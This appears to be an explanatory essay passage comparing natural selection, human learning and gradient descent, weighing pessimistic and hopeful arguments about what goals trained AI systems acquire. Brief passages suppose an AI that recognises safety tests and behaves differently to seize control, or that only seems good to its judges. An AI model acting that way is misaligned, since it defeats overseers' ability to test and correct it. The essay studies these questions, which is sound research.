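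After the 30-degree shift, 47.5 percent of the people mostly used the new angle on the old plants. Holton and colleagues call them lumpers and the rest splitters. Lumpers' accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when the second task began, compared with 21 for splitters. Lumpers were also better at predicting the winter position of a plant for which they had never received winter feedback (81 percent accuracy against 69), but they remembered the individual summer positions less well (60 percent against 67).

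This is the clearest sign in these studies that human learning resembles gradient descent, because the networks reproduced people's successes and failures together. It still doesn't identify the brain's learning rule. Holton and colleagues could turn a network from a lumper into a splitter just by giving it larger starting weights, and both kinds of network learned by gradient descent. Since the same rule can produce either heavy forgetting or very little, the amount a person forgets isn't a reliable guide to the rule the brain uses. The researchers also don't know of anything in the brain that corresponds to the size of a network's starting weights.

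## Which process matches which, and what follows for the goals of AI systems

Even if evolution, brains and AI training all followed gradients, any prediction of AI goals from biology would depend on which part of biology is compared with which part of training. A comparison with primate evolution leads to different predictions than a comparison with a child's upbringing, and people who agree about the mathematics still disagree about which comparison to use.

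### Outer and inner loops

An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns disappears when the animal dies. Its offspring inherit genes shaped by selection and start learning again from what those genes provide. Selection is therefore an outer loop, a slow process that shapes a learner, and learning within a lifetime is the inner loop.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, writes the inner loop as

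θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ηP∇L(θₙ)

Here θₙ is the list of weights after n steps, L measures success, η is the step size, and P is a matrix that rescales the gradient, as a metric does. After each lifetime, the weights reset and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights θ₀ and the learning rule, including η and P. In Grimmer's model, the outer loop is noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, a result similar to Sourbut's.

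Grimmer also models childhood as a series of tasks in which each failure carries a risk of death. Suppose quick learners have a 90 percent chance of surviving their first dangerous task and a 99 percent chance of surviving each of the next two. Thorough learners have chances of 80, 95 and 100 percent on the same three tasks. The thorough learners end up more skilled, but only 76 percent of them survive childhood, compared with 88 percent of the quick ones. So selection can favour fast learning over the best final performance.

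### Two ways to match biology with AI

Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the human genome corresponds to the code engineers write to train a model. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model in use. Engineers take the place of evolution, which has no counterpart inside the computer. Pope also thinks that learning within a lifetime matches training better than evolution does.

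Sourbut has described a different pairing, close to Buckman's, in which evolution corresponds to training the weights and a lifetime to in-context learning. He said he often used it before developers began training models on human feedback, a method in which one model learns to predict which answers people prefer and its scores train another model. Sourbut compares the scoring model to the more hardwired parts of the brain and the model it trains to the more flexible parts, which is closer to Byrnes's pairing.

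#### Size and speed

Size estimates support the objection to Buckman's pairing that a genome is too small to set each synapse the way training sets each weight. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. A common estimate for the brain is 100 trillion synapses, or more than 30,000 for every base.

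The two loops also run at very different speeds. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each change that selection makes to the genome. Almost all of this learning used to be lost with each generation. Pope argues that once people could pass knowledge on through culture, keeping even a ten-thousandth of it would have let culture advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. He thinks this explains humanity's sudden rise, and that AI developers have no similar body of lost learning to start preserving. The figures are very rough, because nobody knows what should count as one update of a brain, and the comparison assumes that each update stores at least as much as one generation of selection.

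The number of words our ancestors heard is weak evidence for matching evolution with training, because hearing words doesn't write them into the genome. Grimmer calculates that an unbroken line of people hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words, compared with the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation to our ancestors' genome. At ten bits per generation and 20 years per generation, 100,000 years would add about 6 kilobytes.

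#### Who designs the learner

Byrnes divides the evolution analogy into three claims: programmers run an outer search that finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent without further help from the search. He doubts that all three will be true of human-level AI. Automated search is good at finding programs that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers. He argues that learning algorithms rest on simple principles but take a lot of computation to test, so people have designed them by hand.

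In-context learning complicates this argument because nobody programmed it into language models; it emerged as gradient descent trained them to predict text. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level AI. A model with fixed weights loses what it learned in context when that context is gone, whereas a person working on a problem keeps making lasting revisions to what they know.

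One way to judge a pairing is by what it predicts. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, a forum discussion, lists many parallels between selection and training. For example, networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs tend to do worse overall, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary ones when there is no antibiotic. A critic replies that such parallels are easy to find after the fact. The comparison with brains has done more to guide research, inspiring convolutional networks for images and the replay of stored experience.

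The same critic points out that selection and training make different solutions easy to find. A mutation can lead to a brain that takes ten million steps in sequence, as long as this doesn't use too much energy. A language model can take far fewer steps per token. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate about 500 for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers and roughly four steps in each. The model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning, but training still builds its abilities from fairly short calculations.

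### Simulating the outer loop

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) bred networks for their ability to learn. In each generation they trained the networks briefly by gradient descent and selected parents by their scores after training. The offspring inherited the parents' weights from before training, with small random changes. This matches biology, where children inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents learned.

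In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the bred networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps, no better than untrained networks. Networks that learned the task directly, by SGD or by ordinary simulated evolution, balanced it for the full 1,000 steps allowed. Yet Midler and Vazquez found that the bred networks chose the same direction to push, left or right, as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

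In another task, networks learned the attributes of various plants and animals. Breeding for 4,000 generations didn't improve their performance, but they then needed only 148 passes through the data to master the task, compared with 1,597 for networks with no breeding. Networks normally learn to distinguish plants from animals before they distinguish birds from fish, but during breeding the networks came to make both distinctions together.

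So an outer loop can improve learning without supplying the skill to be learned. The journal eLife assessed the evidence as incomplete and said it is unclear how much these models differ from earlier ones. Midler and Vazquez also bred and trained the networks on the same task, so the advantage might not carry over to new tasks.

In *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, Ailun Shen (2025) evolved mathematical formulas and used them to train networks in place of the usual gradients. Some of the formulas closely approximated the gradients, and networks could learn with them. Shen calls this the first quantitative evidence that gradient descent can emerge from evolution. The formulas replaced one part of an existing training method, so the result doesn't show that evolution would invent the whole method. It does make it more plausible that selection could have built brains that follow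 gradients.

### The argument from evolution

The best-known argument from biology to AI goals goes as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave more descendants.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, sweet food and friendship. They now use contraception and sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has almost no calories.
3. AI training is the same kind of process. It adjusts a system's inner workings until the system does well by some outward measure, and nobody chooses the goals that form inside.
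4. So AI systems will probably want things other than what their developers train them for.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in their book, which claims that building a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says the book uses evolution as a cautionary tale. The summary also says that engineers know even less about how a model's weights determine its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA determines a person's.

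The analogy supports only part of the book's conclusion, that the connection between what a system was trained for and what it wants is complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that some of the complications will be hard to detect and repair, because they will appear only after an AI has thought about its own goals, become much more capable or built other AIs. Someone could accept the lesson from evolution and still disagree with them about that.

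#### The differences Yudkowsky and Soares list

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that evolution and AI training are alike in every way. They list several differences:

- *The data differ.* Our ancestors had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups. Language models learn from human writing and artificial problems.
- *Selection works through a bottleneck.* It has to build a whole brain from a small genome, so it favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does.
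- *Gradient descent learns more per step.* For each batch of text, it calculates how every one of billions of weights should change.
- *Selection can redesign more.* It can change how an organism develops, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose layout engineers have fixed.

The genomic bottleneck may explain why some people value honesty for its own sake. Our ancestors benefited from seeming honest, but their genes could not encode every situation in which lying would help them. Making people value honesty was a simpler solution. A large network can store many more special cases, so training may not push it toward the same solution.

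Predicting AI goals from evolution is compatible with stressing how much evolution differs from training. Evolution provides one counterexample, which is enough to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. The differences are a reason not to expect human-like kindness to arise by itself. But the less training resembles evolution, the less we can infer from evolution about how often training will produce unintended goals, or how harmful those goals will be.

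### Objections to the argument from evolution

#### Selection acts on genomes

Pope objects that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by shaping a learning process and a system of rewards through which each person's values then formed from experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, without a genome in between. Pope argues that if we know how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has experienced, also knowing the evolutionary history doesn't help us predict that person's values.

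He adds that our ancestors couldn't have evolved to value genetic fitness itself, because none of them had the concept. Selection needs variation, and no one valued fitness more than anyone else did. Current language models, by contrast, can explain both genetic fitness and what their developers want from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a motive is different from having it, just as an AI can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right, but evolution doesn't show whether training will turn an AI's understanding of human wishes into a motive, because our ancestors had no understanding of fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive.

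Pope also rejects the idea that modern humans are like a trained system in unfamiliar conditions. A child born today learns in today's world, so Pope considers each childhood a new training run. A defender of the analogy can answer that evolution trained the genome, which is now in unfamiliar conditions. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ in which variables correspond to a network's weights.

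Switching to the lifetime comparison doesn't remove the warning. Suppose pressing a button would activate the reward circuits in someone's brain as strongly as possible, but would also kill a member of their family. Pope expects most people to refuse. So on his own account, people end up wanting something other than the reward that trained them. He finds this fairly reassuring, because what people come to value still has a lot to do with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to eliminate them.

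#### What evolution was selecting for

In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist questions the premise that evolution selected for a single thing. A farmer who breeds cows for milk could also say the cows are selected for fitness, since those that give more milk leave more calves. If we describe the farmer's objective as milk, we could describe evolution's objective as finding food, attracting mates, making allies and avoiding disease. Humans do want most of those things, so evolution looks more successful at giving humans the goals it selected for.

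Evolution's objective is ambiguous because nobody wrote one down in advance. AI developers do write down a loss or a reward, but it may not express what they intended, or the system may pursue something that was only correlated with low loss during training.

The optimist also argues that selection gives much less guidance than training. Selection depends only on how many descendants an organism leaves, while developers can specify the right response to billions of inputs. Specifying so many responses rules out many more of the strange solutions a system might find.

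The pessimist answers that our ancestors would also have seemed to maximise fitness until their environment changed. The optimist doubts this, because a careful observer of early humans could have predicted that they would care about sex, sugar and fun once they had technology.

The pessimist and the optimist also disagree about how precise training has to be. The pessimist supposes that a good future might require specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals. If so, only about one possible set of goals in 10³⁰ would be acceptable, and making AI behave in more human ways might supply just a few bits. The optimist thinks a rough approximation to human values could preserve much of what matters. Evolution doesn't clearly settle this. Humans missed one target, but we can't infer from that how large the acceptable target for an AI is.

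#### Developers can correct what they see

Evolution works without foresight or any inspection of minds. Developers can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and then change the training. They can also partly examine its internal activity and penalise attempts to gain power, which natural selection often favoured.

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these advantages belong to the whole process of developing an AI, while the analogy is about what a single training run produces. That reading is fair, but the danger depends on the whole process. The more important reply is that developers can correct only what they notice. They can't safely test how an AI would behave if it could seize control, and a capable AI might recognise a simulated opportunity as a test. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well tests predict behaviour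 in conditions developers can't reproduce.

#### Selective breeding

Some critics think training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose which traits to reward and the environment the animals live in, and have produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. The optimist in Davis's dialogue expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence and kept selecting for friendliness, the dogs would stay roughly friendly even as they became smarter than humans.

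The pessimist replies that breeding sometimes goes wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects began eating larvae instead of having fewer offspring. Breeders who chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

The hens show what happens when the objective is badly chosen, since the breeders wanted more eggs from the coop but selected each hen for outdoing the others. The optimist is right that a more careful breeder could have anticipated this. Contraception is a different kind of failure, in which the objective stayed the same but new technology broke the link between sex and reproduction. Dogs provide little evidence about that kind of failure, because no dog has ever had as much power over its surroundings as humans have gained over theirs.

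Breeding also works through genomes, so it has the same bottleneck as natural selection. Gradient descent can make finer changes and build complex abilities from random weights. Breeders mostly rely on existing traits, and the optimist doubts they could ever produce an animal that speaks perfect English. Breeding is therefore a better model of the developers' choice of what to reward, and a lifetime of learning is a better model of how the system changes in response.

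### The hopeful argument from human learning

The lifetime comparison also supports an argument for optimism:

1. People acquire most of their particular values by learning from experience and reward.
2. AI training is a similar process.
3. Many people end up caring about others.
4. So AI systems could come to care about people too, if developers give them suitable experience and rewards.

Pope prefers evidence from human learning partly because there is much more of it. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have each learned separately, and scientists can study that learning as it happens. He once gave human learning about 60 percent of the weight, and human evolution about 4 percent, in predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training. He has since moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

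The main difficulty is that innate rewards shape a child along with experience. An article in Asterisk explains Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired and supplies the rewards. It rewards food, warmth, play and social contact because a signal about reproductive success would come too late for a young animal to learn from it.

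A hardwired system can't contain modern concepts such as "respected colleague", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make the connection in three steps:

1. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as laughter or fear.
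2. It keeps the inputs that help its predictions and weakens the others.
3. The learned pattern can then set off the innate reaction, even in situations that no ancestor encountered.

The brain can generate rewards by making complex internal comparisons, as it does in songbirds. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird learned from its tutor, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. But according to the article, Byrnes's theory is far from confirmed in detail.

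If something like this theory is right, human kindness depends on particular innate rewards as well as on learning. An AI with the same learning rule as the cortex and the same experiences as a human could still develop different motives if its rewards were different. Developers would have to find rewards that lead to concern for others. The article suggests that neuroscience could help them if future AI systems have a brain-like design. Byrnes expects that they will, but the theory will be much less useful if language models can reach general intelligence without such a design.

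In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human kindness comes partly from how our ancestors predicted one another. Because their brains were so similar, the easiest method was to use their own brains as models, which may be why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. A language model also has to predict people, but it has no human body or brain to use as a template, so it may learn to predict pain without anything like sympathy.

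An optimist can reply that developers don't need to repeat the history that made people kind. Language models learn from the writing of people who are already kind, and developers can then reward the behaviour they want. They control the rewards more fully than parents do, because a child's brain may also find cruelty or cheating rewarding. The optimist in Davis's dialogue thinks that pretraining on human text, followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning, may simply produce a helpful assistant. The pessimist answers that training has selected the assistant for seeming good to the people who judge it. Human development can't settle this disagreement, because no child learns values mainly by predicting text.

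### What each argument needs

The five requirements for sameness of computation affect the two arguments differently:

| Requirement | Argument from evolution | Hopeful argument |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Genes build a learner, while weights produce behaviour directly | Synapses and weights are a closer match |
| Objective | Reproduction and a training loss have little in common | Innate human rewards may differ from those developers choose |
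| Direction | The metric affects which of several equally good solutions appears | The same is true, and the brain's metric is unknown |
| Route | Selection gets far less information per step than backpropagation | A different route may provide different information or side effects |
| Response to change | Selection adapts slowly to new technology, while developers can retrain | People keep learning, while a model's weights usually stay fixed in use |

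Humans are a counterexample to the claim that optimizing a system for a goal always makes the system want that goal, whether or not selection follows a gradient. This modest form of the argument from evolution requires only a process that improved some measure by changing what was inside the organism.

The prediction that AI systems will probably have goals their developers don't want requires much more, because training must also share the features that made human goals diverge from fitness. If the cause was the genome's bottleneck or our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness, the prediction gets little support, because training has neither feature. If the cause was that several motives worked equally well until conditions changed, the prediction gets more support, because that can happen in any kind of training.

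The hopeful argument needs a closer match than the modest form of the argument from evolution, because it predicts a particular result, concern for people, and many other results would count as failures. Similar variables and updates would help, but the rewards would also have to be similar in the ways that produce concern for others. The five requirements alone are not enough to support either argument, because none of them concerns the learner's starting point or data.

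### One rule can lead to different goals

Suppose a learner judges the value of food by the formula w₁ × sweetness + w₂ × energy. In training, every food has a sweetness of 1, an energy of 1 and a true value of 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because the two features always occur together. The results depend on the starting weights:

| Starting weights | After training | Value of a sweet drink with no energy | Value of an unsweetened food with an energy of 1 |
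|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | (1.25, −0.25) | 1.25 | −0.25 |

Both learners perform perfectly on every food in training. They had the same update rule, objective and data, but one is now strongly attracted to diet drinks and avoids unsweetened food.

The metric can also affect which solution the learner reaches. If it starts from (0, 0) but w₁ changes nine times as much as w₂ for the same gradient, it ends at (0.9, 0.1). The same happens in Lande's equation when one trait has nine times as much heritable variance as another. So even if evolution and AI training both count as natural gradient descent, they can reach different solutions that work equally well.

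Better data can remove the problem. If training also includes a diet drink, which is sweet but has no energy and a true value of 0, only the weights (0, 1) fit both examples, and gradient descent reaches them from any starting point. This is a simple example of the optimist's argument for detailed supervision. It works if the developers think of including the diet drink before the learner encounters one.

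In large networks, the layout also affects which solution training finds. Many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, and some behaviours correspond to far more settings than others. The optimist in Davis's dialogue cites the view that this imbalance favours simple behaviour and explains why networks generalize at all. If so, the relation between weights and behaviour may matter more than the update rule, and a shared update rule in brains and AI systems would be weaker evidence about their goals.

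#### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can also give the same output for every input but respond differently to the same change in their weights. In the two-weight network, gradient descent from (0.5, 3) ends near (0.81, 3.07), and from (3, 0.5) it ends near (3.07, 0.81). Both resulting networks multiply any input by 2.5. But raising the first weight by 0.1 increases the output for an input of 2 from 5 to 5.61 in the first network and to 5.16 in the second.

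Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a much more striking difference of this kind. They began with networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each network drew one picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, which the program made by altering the parent networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons. Visitors usually had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of breeding led to a picture of a skull.

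Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form without changing what it calculated. They then started a second network with the same layout from random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

Because each neuron responds to every point in the picture, the researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The bred network had only 24 distinct activity patterns. The SGD network had many more, and none seemed to represent the symmetry until the final layer.

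The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. They found the same contrast in two other pictures, and also when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one by one.

The skull example is only loosely comparable to an AI's goals. The two networks produce the same output for every possible input, so neither has a hidden undesirable behaviour that a new situation could reveal. They differ in how their outputs would change if their weights were changed further. This could still matter for an AI that developers keep training, because the same correction might have an orderly effect on one system and unpredictable side effects on another that had behaved identically until then.

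The experiment also doesn't show that evolution organizes networks better than SGD does. The bred network grew from smaller networks as people's choices changed, while the SGD network had a fixed layout, random starting weights and a single target. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution would often produce similar disorder if it had a single fixed target, and that SGD might produce much less if researchers used it to search for novelty.
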